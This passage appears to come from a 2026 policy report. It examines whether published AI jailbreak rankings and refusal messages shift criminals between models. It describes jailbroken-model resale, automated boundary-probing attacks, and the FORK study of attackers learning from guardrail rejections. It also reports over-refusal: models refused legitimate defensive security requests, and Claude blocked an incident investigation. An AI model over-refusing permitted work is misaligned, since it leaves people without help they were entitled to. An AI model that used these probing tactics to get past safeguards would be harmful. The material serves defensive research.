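Other people pay for services that promise AI without limits. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription called Luciferus, which its seller offers as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Buyers of such services often do not know which model they are getting. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that one "hacker AI", whose code leaked, was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral with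 instructions to pretend that it had no restrictions. It mostly summarised public articles on cybersecurity. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

When criminals buy access to a jailbroken model, the seller chooses the model, so a safety ranking that only a few sellers read could affect many attackers. In August 2026, a month after FAR.AI ranked Grok last, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that a chatbot for criminals called Kriminal.ai was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. This timing doesn't show that the ranking led the seller to Grok, because criminals had already found Grok useful. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a similar product, built on Grok, that someone advertised in February 2025, well over a year before FAR.AI published anything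 about Grok.

### Capability, price, privacy and habit

Weak safeguards are only one reason to choose a model, and the others sometimes pull the opposite way.

Capability draws attackers towards protected models. One forum user in the study by Dupont and colleagues offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak, although Claude had a reputation for being the hardest to break. Another said that models run at home had less than 1% of the speed and power of commercial ones. ReliaQuest found a market for accounts meant for vetted security professionals, which give access to versions of the best models with fewer restrictions. One seller first asked $140 for an account and later as much as $600.

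Buyers in this market want a strong model with some of its protection removed, rather than the least protected model. One forum user listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the models to get this way. Timm and colleagues had tested both as predecessors of the models in FAR.AI's ranking and found no universal jailbreak for either. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real. If they were, a few hundred dollars would buy a way around the safeguards that FAR.AI's search had failed to find, at least for hacking. The cost to jailbreak a model does not account for this route.

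Price seems to matter less than one might expect, partly because criminals steal access, and an attacker who isn't paying full price has less reason to settle for a cheap model. On one forum, a seller offered accounts for $80 each that included a $250-a-month Google AI subscription. Some hackers in Cisco's logs appeared to be using other companies' accounts.

Attackers who want privacy tend towards models they can run themselves. Experienced forum users assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. An attacker who moves to an offline model may therefore be avoiding monitoring rather than refusals. Refusal rates and attack success rates do not measure monitoring, so a model could score badly on both and still deter a criminal who fears arrest.

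Habit and convenience also have a large effect on which models attackers choose. In the study by 10a Labs, a single family of uncensored models, Dolphin, powered 30% of the applications, mainly because people could install it with one command from Ollama, a popular service for running models at home. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, not in November, when the supply of uncensored models jumped. ChatGPT's lead in forum conversations probably also reflects its fame.

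These reasons suggest that attackers look for a model that is permissive enough and then choose by quality, convenience and risk. If so, a published difference between 2% and 4% would change few attackers' choices. A difference like the one between Grok and Claude in FAR.AI's ranking could change more, but attackers also notice differences like that for themselves.

### Do published scores influence the choice?

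None of these studies separates the effect of an official score from the effect of the weakness it describes, and no public study appears to. Two exchanges in the conversations that Dupont and colleagues collected come closest. When a user asked for a Claude jailbreak, another user replied that Claude was hard because its developer had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. The second user treated a public figure from a developer as evidence of how strong the safeguards were. But a bounty is not a test result, the user was unsure what it had been for, and nobody in the exchange switched models because of it. On another forum, a user posted a link to an academic paper on a new jailbreaking method. So some attackers read published research, at least when it contains a method they might use.

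An event study could go further. Economists use this method to measure how something changes around the date of an announcement. Here the announcement would be FAR.AI's ranking of July 2026. Researchers would count forum threads in which people use each model or ask how to jailbreak it, before and after that date. They would use models missing from the ranking as a comparison, to allow for changes that affect every model. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

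| | Threads in the three months before | Threads in the three months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked model | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Unranked models | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |

If the lowest-ranked model had followed the same trend as the others, it would have had 48 threads after the ranking. It had 60, so the estimated effect is an increase of 25%. With counts this small, chance could easily explain the difference. If the threads are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 28% to a rise of 116%. Researchers would need about six times as many threads to distinguish a 25% increase from chance. That many may be hard to find, since none of the AI topics that Hughes and colleagues tracked had more than 100 threads in any month.

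Displacement would also distort the comparison. Suppose the 12 extra threads came from people who would otherwise have used the unranked models. Those models would have 48 threads instead of 60, and the same calculation would give an increase of 56%, more than double the true figure. Researchers could instead use products that attackers use for other purposes, such as voice cloning, as the comparison, but interest in those might follow a different trend.

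Forum threads only record what people say, so the study should also count misuse that developers detect on their own systems. A developer that ranks badly will probably look harder for misuse and find more, even if the amount hasn't increased. To avoid this, it would have to run the same detection software on its records from before and after the ranking. Only the developers have these records, and one that ranked last would be reluctant to publish the result.

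Other events could also distort the results. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in the same month, which must have prompted discussion too. Researchers would have to exclude the many threads on these forums that only pass on news. Repeating the study each time FAR.AI updates its ranking would reduce the chance that the result was a coincidence.

FAR.AI mistakenly suggested that cheap jailbreaks for Grok worked in biology. Attempts to get biological help from Grok should have risen after the announcement if attackers act on published claims, and stayed level if they act only on weaknesses they find themselves. Because the suggestion was wrong, this comparison could separate the effect of the claim from the effect of a real weakness, though there may be too few attempts to measure a change.

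### When a move to a weaker model helps defenders

ReliaQuest argues that displacement can be a success for safeguards, because criminals pushed from the best models to less capable or less reliable ones use AI less effectively. Hughes and colleagues similarly conclude that safeguards add enough trouble and expense to hold back large-scale misuse, even though determined people get around them.

Suppose that help from the best closed model is worth 100 to an attacker and help from the best uncensored model is worth 10. Without safeguards, the closed model gives usable help in 90% of attempts, so an attempt is worth 90 on average. Safeguards cut the success rate to 2%, so an attempt is worth 2. The attacker switches to the uncensored model, which also helps in 90% of attempts, so an attempt is worth 9. Switching recovers 7 of the 88 lost to safeguards, which leaves the attacker far worse off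 than before.

The size of this benefit depends on how far uncensored models lag behind. If help from the best uncensored model were worth 80 instead of 10, the attacker would still get 72 after moving. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models".

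An attacker may not be able to use the best open models, though. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most people only have the hardware for small ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying these models takes money and expertise. A casual misuser or a small criminal business therefore probably loses more capability through displacement than a skilled group or a state does.

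For simple crimes, a small model may be all an attacker needs. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured how much practical help various models gave with such crimes. The most helpful was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, and the least helpful was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger and newer models did not generally give more help. A fraudster who switched from Claude to the small Llama model would have gotten more help, but the gain may have been small, because even the most helpful models rarely gave more than someone could find with a basic internet search.

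The argument also supports safeguards better than it supports ranking them publicly. An attacker who gives up on Claude and downloads a small uncensored model loses a lot of capability, but one who reads FAR.AI's ranking and moves from Claude to Grok may lose very little.

Safeguards can drive defenders, as well as attackers, to other models. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

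Finally, when attackers move to models they run themselves, a developer can no longer ban their accounts, study their methods or pass evidence to the police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models without the closed models' developers seeing. An attacker who left a closed model because of its safeguards could then return with a way to bypass them.

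## What happened when other fields made protection visible?

Nobody appears to have measured how a published AI safety score changes attackers' choices, but researchers have measured similar reactions among car thieves, terrorists and hackers. When attackers could see which targets had protection, between about a fifth and roughly all of the prevented attacks moved elsewhere. Unprotected targets seem to have become safer too when protection was hidden. The results are less consistent for software flaws, the closest case to AI.

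### Hidden trackers and visible locks

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. It starts transmitting only after the owner reports a theft, and the police then follow its signal. Thieves can't see which cars have one, so it makes every car in the area riskier to steal, though it doesn't stop a thief from picking its owner's car. A thief can see a steering-wheel lock through the window and move on to the next car, so the lock may protect its owner by shifting the theft to a neighbour.

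Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied car theft as LoJack spread from Massachusetts, where it first appeared in 1986, to 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary of their working paper. At that rate, in a hypothetical city with 100,000 cars and 2,000 thefts a year, LoJacks in 2% of the cars would prevent about 667 thefts a year, or a third. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than 10% of the benefit, and the rest went to people who had not bought a LoJack. Other crimes did not change appreciably.

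A small number of devices can have such a large effect because each professional thief steals many cars. At 2% coverage, a thief who takes 100 cars a year has an 87% chance of taking at least one with LoJack. The workshops that break up stolen cars for parts run the same risk, and LoJack led to the closure of 53 of them in Los Angeles alone.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for the British Home Office, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) found that in four of ten states with LoJack, car theft had peaked before LoJack arrived. Boston fits the theory better, since car theft there fell from 1986 while violent crime kept rising until 1991. Morgan and colleagues conclude that LoJack may have helped reverse the trend in some places but was certainly not the only cause.

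### The same tracker, advertised

Ayres and Levitt measured only the hidden device, so their study cannot show what a visible one would have done. Evidence on that comes from Mexico, where Ford began fitting LoJack free to certain new models in four states in 2001. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid even though they could not see the transmitter.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses thefts that Mexican insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004, by car model, state and year. It compares each group of cars with itself before and after LoJack arrived, allowing for existing trends in each state. It does not use other states for comparison, because thieves might have gone there instead.

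| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Ford models, in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models, in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of cars protected by LoJack fell by 48%, while thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52%. About 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other states. In states within 320 km, the risk of theft for those models rose by 156%. The thieves probably targeted the same models because they wanted parts, which often do not fit other models.

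The 18% figure is uncertain. The study found no clear sign that thefts moved to other models within the four states, but the range for those cars is wide enough to include 165 extra thefts a year, which would cancel the whole gain. The range for the protected cars is probably too narrow, because only four states had LoJack. An earlier draft, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, used data up to August 2005 and a different statistical model, and concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved elsewhere.

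Protection under the Mexican scheme also became partly hidden after a year, when owners had to pay about $100 to keep the tracking service and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so a 60% chance of protection deterred thieves nearly as well as certain protection, though thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

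### Metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) asked whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. They analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 using vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect one type rising as another falls. They also tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began.

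Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found roughly one new attack of another complex kind for each hijacking prevented. Even if that is right, total harm may have fallen, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people and a kidnapping usually endangers one.

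The study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 1973 could have affected the results. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, reports that the review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any policy. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they may shift attacks elsewhere. Some substitution is likely, but the one-for-one figure is a rough estimate.

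### Software flaws before and after publication

Software and AI makers, unlike those of cars and airports, can repair a weakness after someone reports it. Publishing a flaw warns users and pressures the maker, but it also informs attackers. The maker's patch then protects only the users who install it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users. They collected data in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and checked the traffic against 328 flaws. Attackers tried to use 44 of them. At any time, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

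Arora and colleagues compared changes in attacks on published and secret flaws, and estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day per computer. Their averages show attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but their calculation mistakenly counts this as a rise. Correcting the error reduces the estimate to about 0.27, nearly all of it due to one high and very uncertain reading for secret flaws in the first period. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws gave 0.11. Publication probably increased attacks a little, but there is too little data to estimate by how much.

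The results for patches conflict. In the regression, patching a published flaw was associated with 0.17 more attacks a day. In another model, which also accounted for the time since publication and patching, attacks dropped sharply. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. This suggests that attackers learn from patches, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. They may also prefer popular products, whose makers release patches faster.

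Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, had far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a summary by Bhattacharya. They compared flaws that finders made public immediately with flaws that finders first reported privately. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner, reach more firms and end sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that the attacks ended sooner because defenders had protected themselves sooner.

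The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, when fewer computers are protected. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks after either a private report or an immediate announcement. After a private report, the attacks are spread evenly over ten weeks. The share of unprotected computers starts at 100% and falls by ten percentage points a week, so 550 attacks succeed. After an immediate announcement, the attacks are spread evenly over the first five weeks. If defenders protect computers at the same rate as before, 800 attacks succeed. If they protect them twice as fast, 600 succeed.

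Some attackers know about a software flaw long before the public does. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that used a flaw before its publication. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before publication, for an average of 312 days. Fifteen of them had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, attacks using these flaws increased by as much as 100,000 times.

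Bilge and Dumitras had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Growing attacks often lead to a flaw's discovery, so some of the increase might have happened without disclosure. They also counted distinct malicious files, some of which were repackaged copies. Still, these problems could hardly explain the largest increases. The finding is compatible with Mitra and Ransbotham's because Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making a flaw public, while Bilge and Dumitras compared each flaw before and after it became public.

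All these data are at least 15 years old, and attackers and defenders both work faster now. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for private reporting to help defenders. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before attackers discover it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Turning a patch into a working attack used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. But AI also helps defenders. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before Anthropic released the model to the public.

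### Public scores for software flaws

Two newer systems resemble AI safety scores more closely, because they rate or list flaws that are already public. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited and that have a remedy. Federal civilian agencies must address the listed flaws by a deadline.

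Neither KEV nor EPSS existed when the studies above collected their data, so those studies cannot show whether attackers use them. KEV should mainly help defenders, since every flaw on it is already being exploited and comes with a remedy. It could still alert attackers who had not noticed a flaw, much as publication seems to have done for the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras found. EPSS is a forecast, and a high score could turn out wrong because it led so many users to install the patch that attackers lost interest.

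Researchers could separate these effects by looking at flaws that attackers were already using and comparing those on the KEV list with similar ones not yet on it. They would need to track patching as well as attacks, because the government may add a flaw just as attacks on it are growing, which would make a count of attacks alone misleading. If listing a flaw sped up patching and attacks did not rise, the list would be working as intended.

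### What decides whether publicity helps

Displacement depends mostly on how much attackers can learn about each target. A ranking such as FAR.AI's has the same effect as the Ford dealers' advertising because it names the protected models. An industry-wide average would reveal less, but attackers can still try a model and see whether it refuses. Car thieves find out about LoJack too late, and the nearest equivalent in AI is monitoring that lets a conversation continue and later leads to a ban or a police report. If attackers could not tell which companies did this, they would have reason to be wary of all of them. Such monitoring would probably deter attackers less than LoJack deters thieves, because losing an account is much less serious than being arrested.

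Attackers may also believe a false claim of protection. A prosecutor commenting on Ayres's blog post *Freakonomics of car theft* (Balkinization, 2007) suspected that a fake LoJack sticker would protect a car quite well. An inflated safety score could similarly protect a vulnerable model until someone tested the model.

Displacement also depends on how good the alternatives are. Thieves who wanted parts for a particular Ford had to find another of the same model, while terrorists who wanted hostages could take them in a building instead of on a plane. Someone misusing AI can take the same request to another model or ask the same model for a different kind of help. FAR.AI's results could encourage either, since its random attacks on Grok 4.5 failed in biology but worked in chemistry. A fraudster needs help with neither subject and can get a persuasive email from almost any model. Scores will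 therefore probably displace more attackers when several models can do the job than when only one or two can.

Repairs help most when they are quick and cover most of the targets. Morgan and colleagues studied electronic immobilisers, which stop thieves from starting a car without its key. These first appeared in Australia in 1989 or 1990, but car theft there kept rising until 2001 because thieves could still take older cars. In all seven countries studied, car thefts fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after half of all vehicles had immobilisers. Some of the remaining thieves turned to burglary or robbery to get the keys. Apple's activation lock spread much faster, reaching almost 80% of iPhones within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales had risen by 7% in the year before the lock came out, and fell by 24% in the year after.

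An AI company can strengthen a model on its own servers for every user at once, and attackers cannot inspect the change as they can a software patch. This gives AI an advantage over cars and software. But improving one model protects only that model, just as fitting immobilisers to one make of car protects only that make. Downloadable models without safeguards remain available to attackers, as older cars did to thieves in Australia, but the models never wear out. A fix for one jailbreak may also leave similar ones working. There is some evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that software companies released patches sooner when a flaw became public.

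Publication makes little difference to attackers who already know what it would tell them. Before disclosure, only a few attackers knew about the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied, which may be why attacks grew so much afterward. A safety score reveals less than the details of a software flaw, because it shows that a weakness exists but not how to exploit it. The growth in attacks after disclosure is therefore a better guide to what would happen if someone posted a working jailbreak, and it probably overstates the effect of publishing a score.

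## How much does a refusal reveal?

A published score describes a model's safeguards in general, but a refusal gives an attacker information about one request within seconds. The attacker can then change the request and try again. A bare block reveals only that the request failed, while an explanation may also reveal what to change. In a 2026 experiment, explanations written under cautious rules helped attackers more than honest users. When a guardrail was instead trained against an attacker to write explanations, they greatly helped honest users without measurably helping attackers.

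### From a bare block to an explanation

A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin, and none if the attacker was already certain of the reply. But twenty such replies can in principle single out one possibility among about a million. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that automated search can exploit these signals even when an attacker sees only whether a filter blocked each request.

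An attacker who gets the same message with every block learns only that the request was blocked. A specific explanation can reveal much more, and the danger depends mainly on whether it names a condition the attacker could fake.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. An attacker posing as a supplier emails to say that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent tries to send £4,800 to the new account. A guardrail, a safeguard that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocks the payment. The guardrail could reply in three ways.

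| Reply | What the company's agent does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| "This payment can't be made." | Gives up, so the supplier goes unpaid | Knows only that the payment failed |
| "New bank details need a second email from the supplier." | Waits for the email | Sends a second email |
| "You approved £4,800 to the account ending 21." | Pays the supplier's real account | Finds no condition to meet |

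An attacker who can fake one email can fake two, so they can learn from the second reply how to succeed. The third reply helps the agent just as much, but it refers to the payment the company approved, which the attacker can't change.

Stripe, which processes card payments, already makes a similar distinction. It has a separate code for an expired card, a problem the customer can solve by using another card. When Stripe suspects fraud, it tells merchants to give the customer no details and to present the refusal as a generic decline.

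*FORK* (Man, Shang et al., 2026) cites an older case from cryptography. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that some systems leaked the contents of encrypted messages through their error reports. A server reported whether a message had the right format after decryption. An attacker who sent many altered messages could reconstruct the original from these reports without the key.

### What companies reveal now

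Anthropic's API now reveals more about why it refused a request than it used to. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* said that a blocked reply would come with a code for "refusal" and no further message. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API now usually names one of five policy areas and adds a line such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

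A reply has six possible outcomes (an answer, or a refusal in one of five areas), so it can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Most of this is of little use to someone who asked for malware and already knew the request concerned cybersecurity. It is more useful to an honest programmer who doesn't know why an ordinary question set off a filter.

OpenAI now shows users of some products a fixed message, "This content can't be shown", when a response fails its extra safety checks. Some older versions warn that "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which reveals that the subject was cybersecurity and that earlier requests counted. The new message reveals neither, although OpenAI's public help page explains how the checks work.

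### An attacker who reads every refusal

Man and colleagues studied AI agents that book travel, change payments and do similar tasks for a user. A guardrail checks every action and every reply. When it rejects one, the rejection message is added to the conversation, which the agent, the user and the attacker can all read. The attacker cannot see the guardrail's rules or private reasoning, but can rewrite the user's messages and tool results before the agent sees them. After each rejection, the attacker can adjust and try again.

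The guardrail has a big advantage because it receives a protected copy of the user's original request and a description of the agent's job. Only these can authorise an action with consequences. The agent can take facts from an email or a bank record, but not permission to act. In a second version of the setting, the user is the attacker, so there is no honest request to protect. Man and colleagues call a message safe if it helps the agent complete the honest task without raising the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

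The FORK method trains the guardrail and the attacker against each other without changing either model's weights. Each side has a library of written rules, which a language model revises after each round. Some of the guardrail's rules cover what to block, and others cover what to disclose.

Training used 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same setting with the same tools. A guardrail that blocked every payment would therefore stop a theft but also block the user's legitimate payment. The attacker made five attempts at each harmful goal and read every message from the earlier attempts. A program then checked what had changed in the simulated accounts and files.

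These outcomes showed which rules needed work. If an attack succeeded after a rejection, either a decision had been too lax or a message had revealed too much. The message had probably helped when the honest task succeeded after a rejection. The attacker's rules could use only information a real attacker would see. Each side also faced older versions of its opponent, so that a fix for the latest attack would not reopen an earlier weakness.

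One of the learned rules covers payments that the guardrail rejects because the account is not on a confidential list of approved accounts. The rejection message may give that reason but must not confirm or deny that any other account is on the list, because a series of denials would reveal the list even if no single message did.

The main test had 474 scenarios with an honest user, none of them from the training set. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked. Averaged over three agents, attacks succeeded in 78.4% of scenarios without a guardrail, 55.0% with the best rival guardrail, and 14.1% with FORK. When no attacker was present, the agents completed 87.1% of honest tasks with FORK, compared with 87.6% without a guardrail.

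In another 203 scenarios, where the attacker was the user, FORK cut the average success rate from 62.5% to 27.5%. That is still a large improvement, but FORK did worse in these scenarios, which are the closest to ordinary jailbreaking.

A message can help the agent complete the user's task. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to raise a rent payment by €100, as the landlord's notice required, but the attacker had added false payment details to the notice. These misled the agent, which tried to change the user's Spotify subscription instead. FORK's message pointed out the mistake and identified the rent payment by its number, and the agent then made the right change. The agent completed the task in four of five attempts with FORK, and in none with a guardrail that gave a fixed refusal.

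### Is silence safer?

Man and colleagues also compared different kinds of message, using the weakest of the three agents and a smaller model as the guardrail.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| FORK's learned decisions and explanations | 31.1% | 68.4% |

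The hand-written rules sensibly told the guardrail not to reveal how it detected attacks and not to suggest any step that an attacker could satisfy just by making a claim. The explanations still raised attack success by 9.0 percentage points, and honest completions by only 1.5. On another benchmark, whose attacker does not read the messages, the same change raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. That attacker was weaker in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 9.0-point increase came from the attacker reading the messages.

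A developer choosing between a silent guardrail and hand-written explanations would therefore do better with the silent guardrail. FORK, a third option, completed 9.8 percentage points more honest tasks than the silent guardrail. Their attack success rates differed by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error with 474 scenarios is about six points either way.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the messages, because FORK's decisions had also changed. A second experiment, with a stronger model as the guardrail, separates the two. With learned decisions and a fixed refusal, attacks succeeded in 22.6% of scenarios and the agent completed 60.1% of honest tasks under attack. When the messages were learned too, those figures were 22.1% and 86.1%. In this setting, the fixed refusal therefore lowered honest task completion by 26 points without reducing successful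 attacks.

In the second experiment, an untrained guardrail with a fixed refusal had already cut attack success from 95.0% to 22.8%. Most of the protection therefore came from the basic design, in which the guardrail checks each action against the user's real request. Learned messages mainly made the guardrail less disruptive to honest users.

The results don't show how much attackers learn from a block that comes without an explanation. The attacker could always see whether an action had gone through, so even the silent guardrail revealed whether it had blocked each attempt. Five attempts are also far fewer than an automated search would make. Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might produce different rules and somewhat different results.

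It is doubtful how much of this applies to chatbots, because the comparisons of messages include no scenarios in which the user is the attacker. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, there is no honest task that an explanation could help complete, and the company has no protected record of what an honest user wanted. An explanation could only help other people who ask for something similar for a good reason.

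### Inferring a threshold from frozen accounts

Criminals can learn from a refusal that comes with no message. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) includes a model of money launderers who study which transfers the authorities have frozen. The paper is mainly about how to get banks to share warnings honestly, but any such system has to cope with launderers who adapt.

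In the model, a detector gives each transfer a risk score between 0 and 1, and a regulator freezes those at or above a threshold. Launderers estimate the threshold as the lowest score among past frozen transfers. If those transfers scored 0.91, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.52, the estimate is 0.52. If the threshold is constant, the estimate is never too low, and more freezes can only bring it closer to the true value. The launderers then plan their next transfers by weighing the money they could launder against the risk of detection and the cost of changing their habits.

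Ni and colleagues tested this on 1.4 million artificial transactions. Their detection score is higher when more illicit transfers are found with fewer false alarms. When launderers adapted, the score fell by about 14% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, but by only 1.2% under a policy that gave banks strong incentives to warn early. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to deterrence, because launderers gain little from adapting if the regulator acts before they can benefit.

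The simulated launderers know what score the detector gave each frozen transfer, which real launderers would have to guess. The transactions and the launderers' reactions are also simulated, so the percentages are no guide to real banks. But real banks still face the same basic problem, because they cannot hide a freeze from the account holder, and a fixed threshold becomes easier to find each time they use it.

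### What secrecy costs honest users

Unlike a bank, an AI company can disguise a refusal by quietly passing the request to a more cautious model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports many complaints from paying users that ChatGPT had moved them to another model when a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. OpenAI now promises not to switch models silently when it offers users a faster model during a safety check.

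Anthropic notifies users of its apps when the model switches, and it labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Its filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Without a notice, the user could hardly guess the cause.

Honest users who get no explanation may also respond in a way that makes another refusal more likely, such as by saying they are authorised. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed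 the mention from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. A student who met an unexplained refusal and added "I'm on the blue team" could therefore have made matters worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but users still have to guess why they were refused when the model gives no reason.

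Researchers need to know which safeguard produced a refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how many of the refusals credited to a filter actually came from it. The share was 0%, 45%, or 99%, depending on the set-up, and the model itself had refused the rest. A developer who overlooked this could keep a useless filter and believe that it worked. The researchers could tell the two kinds of refusal apart because, unlike outsiders, they ran the system and knew the filter's fixed message.

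Anthropic's current *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a block by a filter has its own code, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. This difference helps researchers test each layer separately, but it also shows attackers which layer stopped them.

### Defences that work in the open

A developer can limit or charge for probing instead of making refusals less informative. Anthropic counts every refusal towards a user's rate limit. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, it also charges for refusals in some areas, including biology, even if the model has produced no output. It limits these charges to areas where its filters make few mistakes, so cybersecurity refusals with no output are free.

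If each refused request cost one cent, an attacker whose search drew 100,000 refusals would pay $1,000, while an honest user refused three times by mistake would pay three cents. The charge would do less to deter criminals who use stolen accounts, but the rate limit would still slow them down.

Monitoring a whole account can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. If an account sends many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything it sends to certain models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious API activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary suspension. Businesses that build on the API can give each customer an identifier, so that OpenAI can suspend one person, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole business.

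Such rules work well for most people but are hard on security researchers. Suppose a company suspends any account with at least 10 flags in 100 requests, and that flags occur independently. A typical user with a 1% chance of a flag on each request has less than a one in ten million chance of being suspended. An attacker with a 60% chance of a flag on each request is almost certain to be suspended, but a researcher with a 10% chance of a flag still has a 55% chance of being suspended. OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes flag legitimate research and lets users appeal.

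The UK AI Security Institute recommends this kind of monitoring as a defence against automated search. Its own search took hundreds of thousands of requests, sent from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On a normal account, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. An attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, so companies also need to look for patterns across them.

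Finally, a company can safely publish a condition that is hard to fake. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that a user's claim to be authorised does not prove it. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individual security researchers who want fewer restrictions must pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. A refusal can direct everyone to this programme, because knowing the requirements does not help an attacker meet them. The key makes an approved account harder to steal, but the account's owner could still sell access, and people on criminal forums already offer to buy such accounts.

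## Do developers and attackers crowd around the same tests?

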